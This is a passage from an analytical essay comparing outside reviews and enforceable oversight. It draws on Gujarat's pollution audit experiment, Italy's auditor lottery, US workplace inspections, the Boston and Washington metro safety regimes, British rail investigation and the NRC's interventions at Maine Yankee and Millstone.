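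The experiment largely rules out the explanation that the new system attracted better auditors. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more violations under the new one. They had the same qualifications at both sets of plants but different incentives, which matters for anyone who picks reviewers mainly by their credentials.

*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion paper, tested how far reputation had helped under the old system, in which plants chose their own auditors. It could measure the accuracy of 17 audit firms. Fifteen reported too little pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically clear margin. The worst was off by 1.5 standard deviations, but a few were about right. The more accurate firms seemed to earn more, though the sample is too small to be sure, and their clients faced fewer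 costly penalties. This suggests that cleaner plants hired them to reassure the board. If so, an auditor's reputation for accuracy was useful to plants with little to hide, but dirtier plants could still buy a lenient audit.

Auditors could also earn money as environmental consultants. Under the old system, plants that hired a consultant paid about 34,000 rupees on average, more than the typical audit fee. A rule that covers only the audit fee would leave part of the conflict of interest in place.

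Gujarat's board adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, after waiting three years for the court's approval. But 3ie reported that as of 2019 the board had not introduced on-site re-checks, and its officials scrutinised the auditors' reports themselves. A lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been the obstacle. The state was therefore not running the system the experiment tested, and the 80% fall in false reports may not carry over. Pollution boards in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but made no changes.

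India's national rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), are mixed too. They require random assignment of auditors, but they also list audits assigned by the company itself among an auditor's duties, and they leave fees to later guidelines. They bar auditors from having financial ties to the company or checking their own earlier work. These bans are sensible, but Gujarat also had many rules on paper. State pollution boards may also lack the staff to act on an honest report. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reported that 5,671 of the boards' 11,562 posts were vacant.

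### Italy's lottery for town auditors

Italy provides a better test of selection on its own. Local politicians there used to choose the auditors of their own town's accounts. A 2011 law replaced this choice with a lottery. Each town switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, so researchers could compare towns that switched early with those that switched later.

The lottery broke personal ties. Vannutelli found that the share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%, and the share who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%. She also found that towns' net budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly because the towns collected more property tax.

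Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found the opposite effect, with reported surpluses falling by €34 to €42 per resident. They concluded that the new auditors were exposing problems that the old ones had hidden. To test this, they looked for unnatural patterns in the first digits of the accounts, a common sign of invented numbers. The lottery had no effect on these patterns nationally, but it reduced them in the centre and south.

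Both stories are plausible, but they can't both fully explain what happened to the surpluses. The studies define the surplus differently and use different comparison towns. Vannutelli's result looks more reliable, because Barone and colleagues' estimate drops to between €9 and €15 without the most extreme 1% of values at each end, and their own figures show surpluses rising in towns of more than 15,000 people. The disagreement is still a reason not to judge a reviewer's independence by whether the results look better or worse, since an honest auditor may make the books look worse at first. The researchers in Gujarat avoided this problem by measuring the pollution themselves.

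A lottery can also assign an auditor who knows too little. Vannutelli found larger improvements where auditors had more expertise, and she suggests there may be a trade-off between avoiding bias and having good information. The reform was unpopular with at least some of those it constrained, and in December 2019 large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### Inspectors who can impose penalties

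Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had randomly selected for a safety inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected (*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*). According to the US Department of Labor's review of the study, which has the same title, they compared changes over time in the two groups.

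Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings. This is evidence against the claim that inspections seriously damage businesses, though they may still impose some costs on employers.

The injury figures came from workers' compensation claims, as HealthDay's *Workplace inspections reduce job injuries and related costs* noted, so they miss any injury for which nobody filed a claim. The study found that the cost of claims fell more than their number, which suggests that inspected firms were not just discouraging claims. Small injuries are the easiest to hide, so hiding them would have lowered the number of claims more than the cost.

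The inspectors in this experiment worked for the government and could impose penalties, unlike most external reviewers. The experiment measured the effect of their visits, so it can't separate the value of their findings from the threat of penalties. It also didn't vary who chose or paid the inspectors. It is good evidence for independent inspection backed by enforcement, but only weak evidence for advisory reviews.

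A later federal study found much the same. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, had randomly assigned some inspections under a programme for the most hazardous workplaces outside construction. Typical targets had two to four times the national injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. They estimated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

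However, more inspection does not always improve safety much. The Gujarat researchers also tested extra visits by the pollution board's own inspectors. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the board had to inspect and threaten many more plants to get a few to clean up.

### What predicts the violations that private auditors record

Clothing and electronics brands often send private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined the violations such auditors recorded in nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers (figures from Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021). Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also recorded fewer when the team was less experienced or less trained, was all male, or had visited that supplier before.

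Nobody assigned these teams at random or re-checked their work. A supplier that pays for its own audit may really have better conditions, and a factory may have fixed its faults by the time the same team returns. The result on payment fits the Gujarat findings, so bias is probably part of the explanation. The results on training and experience are easier to believe, since an untrained auditor will plausibly miss things. They also suggest that independence alone isn't enough. A reviewer with no ties to the industry, but also no knowledge of it, might find fewer faults.

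### From many factories to one railway

A major-accident review differs from all of these in important ways. Gujarat's auditors measured a few pollutants against fixed limits, and someone could return ten days later and measure them again. A reviewer who concludes that a railway's managers tolerate too much risk has no such measurement to report, and two honest experts might disagree about the conclusion.

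Accidents are also too rare to show quickly whether the reviewers were right. If a railway had a major accident once every 20 years on average and a review halved the risk, the chance of a decade without a major accident would rise from about 61% to about 78%. Ten years without a major accident would therefore be very weak evidence that the review had worked. With only one operator, there is no comparison group either.

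Random assignment is also harder for a high-speed line, because few people understand its signalling, whereas Gujarat could draw on dozens of audit firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. The Gujarat experiment ran for only two years, and the researchers warned that auditors and re-checkers might eventually collude.

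Some of the method can still be used in safety reviews. Someone other than the operator can choose the reviewers and set their fee before anyone knows the findings, and the operator can agree not to offer them consulting work afterwards. Parts of a safety review can also be measured as readily as factory smoke. If reviewers say they opened forty trackside cabinets and found six worn relays, a second team can open eight of the same cabinets, chosen at random, and compare results.

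## Who can compel a railway or metro operator to change?

Boston's metro had an advisory review and a binding one within three years, and the two groups of reviewers found many of the same faults. Nobody can randomly assign metros to one kind of review or the other, but Boston allows a rough comparison. The operator is the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), a state body that runs the city's underground and tram lines along with buses, ferries and commuter trains.

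### Boston's advisory review

On 11 June 2019 an MBTA Red Line train derailed and wrecked signalling equipment, causing months of delays. It was one of several derailments in a few years. Later that month the MBTA's control board appointed three outsiders to review rail safety: Ray LaHood, a former US transportation secretary; Carolyn Flowers, a former acting head of the federal transit agency; and Carmen Bianco, a former president of New York City Transit. Governor Charles Baker and the legislature had set up the board in 2015 to repair the operator's finances and management.

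*Final Report* (LaHood, Flowers and Bianco, 2019) found that the MBTA was missing critical maintenance inspections and often had no record of which ones it had done. Employees were reluctant to report hazards because they feared punishment, and some had given up because their reports never led to action. The MBTA had had nine general managers since 2010, and the panel thought this turnover might be the overriding reason for its poor safety.

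The reviewers also criticised the board that had appointed them, so they probably did not soften the report to please it. The board had pushed managers to speed up construction while holding down running costs, so the same maintenance crews had to serve the building projects and keep the existing railway working. The law also required the board to meet 36 times a year, and preparing for the meetings left staff little time for running the trains.

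The panel made 34 recommendations, containing 61 corrective actions, and the MBTA and its control board accepted the report, according to Metro Magazine's *Panel recommends 34 ways to improve MBTA safety for riders, staff* (2019). This was adoption in principle, but ENR's *Boston's MBTA Put Capital Planning Over Safety, Panel Finds* reported that Steve Poftak, then general manager, said the MBTA would need more funding to improve safety.

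The MBTA's own safety department tracked progress. *Safety Panel Report Update*, by the MBTA's chief safety officer (Ester, 2022), describes a system that marked completed actions green, those in progress yellow and those on hold red. Internal committees reviewed the list at each meeting, and the safety department decided when an action counted as complete. The system included no external check.

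By February 2022 the department counted 66% of the actions as complete, 28% as in progress and 6% as on hold. Banker & Tradesman's *Two Years After Report, T Safety Effort Still Work in Progress* reported that officials partly blamed the pandemic for the four actions on hold. One was a programme of site visits for new staff, which could reasonably wait. The other three were about money, and through them the panel had wanted the MBTA to work out what each department needed to run trains safely and to reconsider the balance between construction and daily operations.

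So the MBTA had put on hold the advice most central to the panel's diagnosis. The month before, its managers and board had in fact moved another $500 million from the operating budget to the construction budget. By then a new board, in place since 2021, had replaced the control board that accepted the panel's report.

### The federal inspection

On 10 April 2022 the doors of a Red Line train trapped a passenger, and the train dragged him to his death. Four days later the Federal Transit Administration (FTA), which funds local transit systems and oversees their safety, told the MBTA that it would inspect the metro. Unlike the 2019 panel, the FTA had a legal right to inspect. Its staff read more than 1,500 documents, held over 200 interviews and spent three weeks on site.

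FTA's *Safety Management Inspection* (2022) made 20 findings about the MBTA, many of them about problems the earlier report had already described. Construction was still taking people away from maintenance, and frontline workers still doubted that anyone would act on the hazards they reported. FTA credited the MBTA with some progress since 2019, including a 74% increase in the safety department's budget. But managers who knew about many of the problems had not worked out which were the most dangerous.

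American light rail systems reported 13 collisions between trains in passenger service from 2017 to 2021. The MBTA had five of these collisions, which accounted for 45 of the 48 injuries.

FTA's *Special Directive No. 22-9* (2022) reported that the MBTA had 5,781 people in 6,679 budgeted posts. Employees told the inspectors that the real shortage was between 1,500 and 2,000 people, because the budget did not count the extra work that construction created. The MBTA's rules allowed some supervisors to work 20 hours in a day and return after four hours off.

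FTA issued four special directives on 15 June, before its final report. These enforceable orders covered track repairs, the movement of disabled trains, the control centre, and staff whose safety certifications had lapsed. Metro Magazine reported deadlines of between 24 hours and 30 days. The MBTA did not have enough rested dispatchers to meet the new limits on working hours, so within days it cut weekday trains on the three main underground lines by roughly a fifth, and passengers waited longer.

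FTA could act even faster. On 25 July, a two-car train with weak brakes rolled out of a yard and travelled about 800 feet along the Red Line. FTA ordered the MBTA to stop and review its procedures with staff, which the MBTA did on 30 July.

FTA issued four more directives with its final report on 31 August. Directive 22-9, on staffing, is typical. It gave the MBTA 30 days to submit a plan with specific actions, dates, the people responsible and a way to verify completion. FTA could revise the plan before approving it. The MBTA could ask FTA to reconsider the directive, but had to obey it in the meantime unless FTA's head agreed to suspend or change it.

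If the MBTA violated the directive or an approved plan, FTA could do any of the following:

- tell it to spend federal money on correcting the fault
- withhold up to 25% of its main federal urban transit grant
- restrict speeds, close a line or shut the whole system, where conditions created a substantial risk of death or injury.

The last power amounts to a condition of operation. The FTA did not need to use it on the Orange Line, because the MBTA itself closed the line for 30 days from 19 August to catch up on repairs.

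### The overseer that rarely used its powers

American states oversee the safety of their own metros day to day, and FTA checks that they do it properly. In Massachusetts, the overseer is the Department of Public Utilities (DPU), which also regulates gas and electricity companies and towing firms. The DPU could already order the MBTA to fix a fault and take it to court if it refused, but FTA found that the DPU rarely used these powers. Corrective plans took almost two years to close on average, and seven of the 16 faults that FTA had found in the DPU's own work in 2019 were still open.

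FTA's *Special Directive No. 22-13* (2022) ordered the DPU to match its staff to the work, decide when it would use its enforcement powers, oversee the MBTA's plans, and examine its own legal independence. The governor appointed most of the MBTA's board and approved the appointment of the DPU's three members, so if the DPU took the MBTA to court, it would be suing part of the governor's administration.

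In this case, the penalties for disobedience were aimed at the state. The FTA could withhold the DPU's oversight grant and up to 5% of the state's main urban transit grant. It could also require the MBTA to spend all of certain federal funds on safety until the DPU met federal standards again.

### Boston since 2022

The directives did not produce a quick recovery. In November 2022 the MBTA had to redo its plans for managing safety information because FTA found them inadequate. In *Resubmittals Required for Corrective Action Plans in Response to Special Directive 22-10* (2022), FTA also questioned whether the MBTA had enough people to manage the work.

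Maura Healey succeeded Baker as governor in January 2023. Two months later the DPU inspected part of the Red Line, and the MBTA could not show that it had repaired known defects. The MBTA slowed trains across the whole metro while it checked the track, and speed restrictions soon covered about a quarter of the network. Healey chose Phil Eng, an engineer who had run the Long Island Rail Road, as general manager, and he took over in April. The FTA issued two more urgent orders that year on the safety of workers on the track.

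Eng closed sections of line for days or weeks at a time so crews could repair them without trains running. The MBTA had removed every speed restriction on its underground and tram lines by 22 December 2024, according to the Massachusetts DPU's *2024 Rail Transit Safety Division Accomplishments*. The MBTA also agreed a new contract with its largest union in 2023 that raised starting pay for bus drivers to $30 an hour, which made recruiting easier. The DPU added 13 full-time staff between 2022 and 2026 and more than doubled its field checks in 2024.

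FTA closed the orders gradually. It accepted that the MBTA had finished its special track repair plan in December 2024, but kept the track directive open for a final check that the MBTA was still following it (FTA, 2024). In April 2025, FTA closed the directive on lapsed certifications (FTA, 2025) and ended the second of the urgent orders after 17 months of monitoring (FTA, *Closure of Immediate Action Letter from September 14, 2023*, 2025). In October 2025, it closed the MBTA's plan for prioritizing risks (FTA, 2025).

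On 11 September 2026, FTA told the DPU that it had met all the federal requirements, and closed the last directive to it. Streetsblog Massachusetts' *After Four Years, FTA Steps Back From Its Oversight of MBTA Safety* (2026) reported that FTA had passed the MBTA's outstanding items from its inspection to the state. Mass Transit's *FTA concludes safety oversight review of MBTA, Massachusetts DPU* quoted Eng as saying that the MBTA had submitted 99% of its corrective plans. Submitted plans have not necessarily been accepted, so it is unclear how much the DPU still has to check.

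LaHood had urged legislators to give the job to a new, independent safety agency. Brian Kane and Chris Dempsey made a similar case in CommonWealth Beacon before Healey took office. The state kept the DPU instead, and it has since become less clear who controls whom. Eng is now also interim state transportation secretary, a post that carried a seat on the MBTA's board at the time of FTA's inspection.

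Chelsea Record's *MBTA continues to successfully advance Green Line modernization investments* (2026) reported that crews were still replacing signals more than a century old in the central tunnel. The first new signals, at Copley, should come into use in March 2027.

### Did legal force make the difference in Boston?

The two lists of corrective actions can be compared at almost the same age. The figures for the second list come from MBTA's *FTA Safety Management Inspection Response* and cover all eight directives to the operator.

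| | 2019 panel | 2022 inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective actions | 61 | 631 |
| Time since the final report | 26 months | 27 months |
| Complete | 66% | 71% |
| Who decided that an action was complete | MBTA's safety department | FTA |

The completion rates are surprisingly close, given that the second list was ten times as long, although its items may have been smaller. FTA also judged the second list more strictly than the MBTA had judged the first. By December 2024 the MBTA had submitted 89% of the actions on the second list as done, but FTA had accepted only 71%. If the MBTA had judged its own work again, it could have reported 89%.

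The MBTA's response to advice about money is a better argument for legal force. The 2019 panel asked the MBTA to work out what its departments needed, and the MBTA put the task on hold. In 2022 FTA ordered a hiring plan and a five-year analysis of the staff needed for operations, maintenance and construction, and of what the MBTA could safely do with its existing staff. The MBTA could not put this work on hold without risking the loss of a quarter of its main federal grant. The pandemic was also easing by then, which removed one of the MBTA's reasons for delay.

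The 2019 panel found that the MBTA's commuter trains were performing well, and it attributed this to clear federal railway rules backed by financial penalties. The commuter trains had the same owner as the metro and ran in the same city, but a private contractor operated them, which may account for part of the difference in performance. The comparison is evidence for standing rules that a regulator enforces, more than for any particular kind of review.

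Legal force explains much less of the track repair. The track directive was issued in June 2022, but the speed restrictions were at their worst the following spring. They were eliminated under a new general manager who was willing to close lines. Massachusetts voters had also made more money available in November 2022 by approving an extra tax on incomes above $1 million for education and transport. When federal oversight ended, Eng said the MBTA's investments were paying off, Mass Transit reported. Governor Healey credited investment and leadership, though a governor has a political interest in saying so.

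The crisis was also worse in 2022. A passenger had just died, and trains kept colliding, derailing or rolling away during the inspection. The events that brought in FTA would have made any governor more willing to spend money, so we can't separate FTA's effect from the effect of the crisis using one city's history.

Both FTA and the operator seem to deserve some credit for the changes. FTA's orders probably account for most of the fast, specific fixes in the summer of 2022, such as the limits on dispatchers' hours. They also kept attention on staffing. Rebuilding the track also took money and managers, and a less capable general manager than Eng might have spent years negotiating extensions with FTA. Even under Eng, FTA extended the deadlines for dozens of actions.

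### Washington's powerless committee

The body that oversaw Washington's Metro in 2009 could not issue orders. On 22 June that year, a Red Line train ran into a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. A faulty track circuit had failed to detect the stopped train, so the automatic controls behaved as if the line ahead were clear. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that Metro had developed a test that could catch this kind of fault but had not made sure its technicians used it.

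The Tri-State Oversight Committee, made up of officials from Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia, was supposed to oversee Metro's safety. It could review accidents and ask for corrective plans, but could not punish Metro for ignoring them. In 2009 Metro barred the committee's monitors from tracks where trains were running, and relented only after The Washington Post reported the ban.

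In 2012 Congress gave FTA the power to inspect metros and issue safety directives, and required each state with a metro to have an overseer that was independent of the operator and could enforce the rules. The three governments around Washington were slow to create one. On 12 January 2015 an electrical fault filled a tunnel near L'Enfant Plaza station with smoke while a train was stuck inside. One passenger died and dozens needed hospital treatment.

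FTA inspected Metro that spring and took over direct oversight from the committee in October. The accident investigator had wanted the Federal Railroad Administration to take over instead. That agency regulates ordinary railways and can fine them, whereas FTA could not impose civil fines on a metro. The transportation secretary, Anthony Foxx, chose FTA anyway, arguing that this would be quicker.

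FTA did have financial leverage over the state governments. When they missed a February 2017 deadline to have a new safety overseer certified, it began withholding 5% of their urban transit grants. They passed matching laws that year to create the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, and Congress gave its consent in August. The commission took over safety oversight from FTA in March 2019.

### Washington's commission and the 7000-series trains

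The new commission has six members, two from each of the three governments, so no single governor controls it, whereas a governor can influence the DPU. Its founding agreement gives it powers at the two highest levels of authority. It can enter the railway, inspect equipment and records, and issue subpoenas. It can also require a corrective plan, approve it and enforce it in court.

The commission can also fine Metro, but the money goes into an account that Metro must spend on safety as the commission directs. This is sensible because a public railway needs that money for repairs. The commission can order Metro to put safety work first in its spending. If that is not enough, it can take a vehicle or a piece of infrastructure out of use, or suspend service on all or part of the railway.

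On 12 October 2021 a Blue Line train derailed in a tunnel near Arlington Cemetery station. Nobody died. Investigators found that the wheels on one axle had moved too far apart, and that the train had apparently derailed earlier that day and run back onto the rails. Metro had known since 2017 that wheels could move on this type of car, the 7000 series. Further checks soon revealed the same fault on other 7000-series cars.

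Five days after the derailment, the commission ordered Metro to remove all 748 cars of the series, about 60% of the fleet, from service by the next morning. Trains then ran only every half hour on most lines and every 15 minutes on the Red Line. Service stayed reduced for months. Far fewer people were using Metro than before the pandemic, so the same order in 2019 would have disrupted many more journeys.

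The commission's order was reasonable on the evidence available on 17 October. Nobody knew then which cars had bad wheels or how quickly a good wheel could go bad, and a second derailment at speed might have killed many people. Most of the cars were probably sound, so removing only those with bad wheels would have disrupted service less. Some passengers will have driven instead, which is riskier than taking the train.

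The order also required Metro to show that the cars were safe before they could return to service. In December the commission accepted a plan for regular wheel inspections and let some cars back. Two weeks later it found that Metro was not following the plan and ordered the cars out again. They began to return in small numbers the following June. The commission could check Metro's compliance and act immediately on what it found, which Boston's 2019 panel could not do. Metro's managers later complained publicly that the commission was too slow to release the cars. They had a fair point that caution had drawbacks, but Metro had broken the terms of the first return within two weeks.

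### How Britain links investigators to a regulator

Britain keeps investigation and enforcement in separate bodies and connects them by law. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch has investigated accidents since 2005. The judge Lord Cullen had recommended an independent investigator after his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove collision in London, which killed 31 people. The branch can demand evidence but can't order a railway to change anything.

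Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch usually addresses its recommendations to the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, even when a train company or Network Rail, which owns most of the track, would have to do the work. Regulations made in 2005 require the regulator to ensure that recommendations are "duly considered and where appropriate acted upon". The regulator must also tell the Branch what action was taken, or why none was.

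In practice the regulator sends each recommendation to the company concerned, asks what it intends to do, and judges whether the answer is good enough. The regulator reports to the investigators within a year and publishes its assessment. If the work is unfinished, it keeps asking and reports again. The operator may still refuse, but it has to give its reasons to a body with engineers who can test them. Spain had no such procedure for the working group's recommendations after the Angrois crash.

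Britain's regulations place the legal duty on the regulator, which is slightly different from an ordinary duty to respond. This avoids the problem of reviewers who disband once they have reported. But the regulator may have approved or overlooked the arrangements that failed, and it is a poor judge of the response to a recommendation that criticises its own work.

Its inspectors can also issue enforceable orders under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. An improvement notice requires an operator that is breaking safety law to fix the breach by a set date. A prohibition notice stops an activity that involves a risk of serious personal injury, immediately if necessary. Ignoring either is a crime punishable by an unlimited fine or up to two years in prison. Operators can appeal to a tribunal. An appeal suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal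 decides otherwise.

An inspector can issue a notice only if they believe that the operator is breaking the law or that there is a risk of serious injury, so an operator's refusal to follow a recommendation is not enough. British law generally requires operators to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which lets them reject a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the danger it removes. Sometimes they will be right to do so. For example, a railway advised to install an expensive system on a line with a few slow trains a day might save more lives by spending the money on level crossings.

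The regulator did issue orders over track workers' safety. The investigators had reported for years on trains hitting or nearly hitting people working on the line, and had recommended better protection. On 3 July 2019 a train killed two workers at Margam in south Wales. That month the regulator served two improvement notices on Network Rail, covering its whole network. Network Rail then almost eliminated working on open lines with only a lookout to warn of approaching trains. Because the deaths and the notices came so close together, it is hard to say, as in Boston, how much of the change was due to the law.

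## Who can compel a nuclear plant operator to change?

Nuclear law puts more of the burden of proof on the operator than British rail law, under which an inspector has to point to a risk of serious injury to stop a train service. A company needs a licence before it can run a reactor, and it has to show that the plant stays within the licence's limits, which are as specific as the maximum power. A nuclear regulator that loses confidence in a plant can therefore keep the reactor shut until the company shows that it meets those limits, without having to prove that an accident is coming.

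The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has up to five members appointed by the president, regulates nuclear plants in the United States. It can make an operator answer questions under oath, order changes, and alter, suspend or revoke the operator's licence. It can also make the operator hire outsiders to check its repairs. The NRC can use all of these powers to enforce a review's findings, but only if it agrees with them. In 1996 it used these powers at two troubled plants in New England, with very different results.

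### Maine Yankee

On 1 December 1995 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, sent Maine's nuclear safety adviser an anonymous letter. The writer claimed to have worked for Yankee Atomic, the engineering firm that served the Maine Yankee plant near Wiscasset, and accused both companies of falsifying a safety analysis. The analysis modelled how the emergency cooling system would perform during a small leak, and it had helped the plant get permission in 1989 to raise its power to 2,700 megawatts of heat. By 3 January the NRC had ordered the plant to return to the 2,440 megawatts allowed by its original licence.

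In May the NRC's inspector general reported that the agency's staff had not policed the plant rigorously. *The Role of State Government in Nuclear Power Regulation* (Zillman, 1998) recounts that Maine's governor, Angus King, then asked for a review by someone other than the NRC, preferably a national laboratory. King could not insist on one because federal law leaves radiation safety to the NRC, although states may block reactors on economic grounds. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, instead commissioned an Independent Safety Assessment from a team led by the NRC.

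NRC (1996) announced that the team would report directly to Jackson. Its head, Edward Jordan, ran an office that analysed operating data from reactors nationwide. The team had 25 members, including six contractors and three people representing the state. According to NRC (2008), the team's NRC staff came from neither the office that licensed reactors nor the regional office that inspected Maine Yankee. Nobody with significant earlier responsibility for regulating the plant could join. King also appointed five citizens to follow the work. Zillman was one of them, so his account isn't a detached one.

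This arrangement separated the reviewers from the plant's usual regulators but not from the NRC, so they might have wanted to show that the agency had missed nothing serious. Zillman thinks they instead had an incentive to report serious faults, because nobody would have believed a finding of trivial ones after the inspector general's report.

The public had less access than the state. Hartmann (1996), who lived two and a half miles from the reactor, complained to Jordan that residents could see the report only a day before the single public meeting, where they had two minutes each to speak. Jordan replied that nobody outside the team, including the operator, had seen a draft, and promised to recommend an earlier public meeting in any future assessment. Withholding the draft from the operator was probably right, since it removed one chance to negotiate the wording, but it also removed a chance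 to correct errors.

### What the team found

The team spent about 4,000 hours on site, by the NRC's later estimate, compared with about 1,800 for the agency's usual special inspections. In October 1996 it rated operations adequate at 2,440 megawatts but did not find that the plant could run safely at 2,700. NRC's *Independent Safety Assessment of Maine Yankee Rates Operations Adequate with Significant Weaknesses* (1996) gave two root causes: economic pressure to contain costs, and complacency that left staff poor at noticing problems.

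"Adequate" was a low grade. Jordan explained to Hartmann that the NRC would have had to shut a plant rated any lower.

One of the worst faults was a cut wire that would have stopped a high-pressure pump from starting automatically to cool the reactor in an accident. The wire had apparently been cut since 1991, and the plant's own tests had missed it until the team's questions prompted a closer look. The NRC's *EA-96-299* (1998), a formal notice of violations, also lists 30 instruments that were not qualified to work under water, although an accident could flood the part of the building where they stood. The company had told the NRC about several of them in 1980.

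The anonymous letter was a poor guide to the danger. The NRC's investigators thought the company had wilfully broken the rules on the cooling analysis, but the agency's staff reviewed the evidence and attributed the violation to bad judgement. Further calculations showed that the gap in the analysis had not affected safety. The cut wire was unrelated to the letter, and the team might never have found it if Jackson had limited them to the allegations.

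### Why Maine Yankee closed

Neither the team nor the NRC ordered the plant to close. The owners promised to spend $10 million on improvements and accepted the resignation of the plant's president. The company itself shut the reactor in December 1996, and soon after, the NRC listed what the company had to fix in how it separated electrical cables and tested safety circuits. Inspectors and the company's own engineers kept finding more problems. In January the NRC put the plant on its watch list of weak performers.

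By May 1997 the owners were looking for a buyer. According to Zillman, they were worried about the repair bill, the remaining life of the steam generators, and whether the plant could compete once New England opened its electricity market. A Pennsylvania utility considered buying the plant, but the two sides remained tens of millions of dollars apart, and the owners closed it permanently on 6 August.

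The NRC pointed out in 2008 that owners of plants with similar or worse problems had paid for the repairs. The review probably hastened the closure by exposing how much work the plant needed, and the other reasons were economic. A condition of operation can't force an owner to invest, but the owner must then either fix the plant or close it, and both protect the people living nearby.

The NRC considered a substantial fine but decided against it because the plant had permanently shut down, new managers were dismantling it safely, and the company ran no other reactors.

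Twelve years later, Vermont's senators asked the NRC for a similar review of Vermont Yankee, a plant in their state where part of a cooling tower had collapsed. The NRC refused. Its chairman, Dale Klein, argued that the inspection programme the NRC had introduced in 2000 covered nearly everything the Maine Yankee team had examined, and did so every year. Inspectors now spent about 2,500 hours a year at a well-run single-reactor plant and roughly twice that at a poorly run one.

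Klein was right that a yearly programme will catch things that a single visit cannot, but the people who run it can share its blind spots. In 2002, two years after the programme began, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's performance ratings had shown no serious problem. A special review by people new to a plant is most useful when there is reason to doubt the regulator as well as the operator, as there was in Maine.

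### Millstone

Northeast Nuclear Energy Company operated the three reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In 1991, before the NRC stepped in, the company began commissioning studies of how it treated employees who reported safety problems. The studies repeatedly found that managers resolved problems badly and tended to punish the people who raised them. A study in January 1996 also found that the company had never carried out the earlier recommendations in a coordinated way. Employees took their concerns to the NRC instead, making an average of 42 allegations a year.

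All three reactors had shut down by the end of March 1996, one for refuelling and the others because of faults in safety equipment. On 28 June the NRC moved them to the lowest category of its watch list (NRC, 1996). After that, none could restart unless the commission's members voted to allow it. The NRC used this condition of operation to give force to two outside reviews.

The first checked the engineering. An order of 14 August required the company to pay an independent team to verify that the company had found and corrected the places where the plant no longer matched its approved design. The company chose the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy, subject to the NRC's approval. Members of the public objected that the firm would be biased because it depended on the nuclear industry for its income and the company had picked and paid it.

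The objection was a good one, and the Gujarat experiment later showed how badly such arrangements can fail. The NRC left the operator to choose and pay the contractor, but it limited the contractor's freedom to be lenient. Under the rules set out in *Millstone Restart Review Process* (Taylor, 1997), individual reviewers could have no previous involvement with the reactor they were checking and no shares in the company. They would do most of their work away from the site. NRC staff would listen to all technical discussions between the two companies, and the contractor would send its findings to the NRC and the operator at the same time. The NRC would also choose which systems the contractor examined in depth, with a state advisory council suggesting some of them, so that the operator could not prepare those systems in advance.

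The contractor put about 160,000 hours of engineering work into the Unit 3 reactor. Callan (1998), in *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3*, reported that the contractor examined 15 of the 88 most important systems in depth, including 11 picked by the state council. It found 580 minor errors and 18 departures from the approved design, none of which would have stopped a safety system from working. NRC inspectors spent another 12,000 hours checking the contractor's work and found further faults. One of these, air that might collect in emergency pumps, proved harmless but led the company to review about 25 more systems.

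The contractor may have found so few serious faults because the company had done its repairs well or because the contractor was lenient. The first explanation is more likely, given the inspectors' own work on the same systems and on one the contractor had not reviewed.

### Outside oversight of how a company treats its staff

The second review was more unusual. The NRC's *EA-96-439*, an order of 24 October 1996, required the company to write a plan for dealing with employees' safety concerns and protecting those who raised them. The company also had to hire an outside organisation, subject to NRC approval, to monitor how it carried out the plan.

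The outsiders, Little Harbor Consultants, could go anywhere on the site once they had security clearance. They observed managers, investigated complaints of harassment and surveyed the staff. They reported to the company and the NRC together at least once a quarter, and the company had to answer every recommendation. An employee who trusted neither the company nor the NRC could take a concern to the consultants, who had to pass it to the NRC. The oversight would last until the company's performance showed that the NRC no longer needed it.

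The order supplied most of what the earlier studies had lacked. It gave the reviewers access and time, required a response, and made the restart of three reactors depend on the result. Because the company was losing money while the reactors were idle, it had a financial reason to take its staff surveys seriously.

Culture is still hard to verify. In 1998, as the restart approached, the NRC learned that a management document had used the phrase "isolate cynics". Managers who truly accepted that critics were useful would probably not have written it. On 19 May, the commissioners told their staff to report on the document. In the same memorandum, they accepted the company's progress on employee concerns, on condition that oversight continued.

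On 15 June 1998, the NRC's four sitting commissioners voted unanimously to approve the restart of Unit 3 (*Commission Voting Record*, 1998). The vote left the final decision to the NRC's senior official, who had to confirm that the company had completed the remaining steps. Unit 2 followed in 1999 under the same orders. The company decided not to restart Unit 1, the oldest.

### Reviews by other nuclear operators

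Most reviewers of nuclear plants cannot order the operator to make changes. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers on loan from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant and grades it from 1 to 5.

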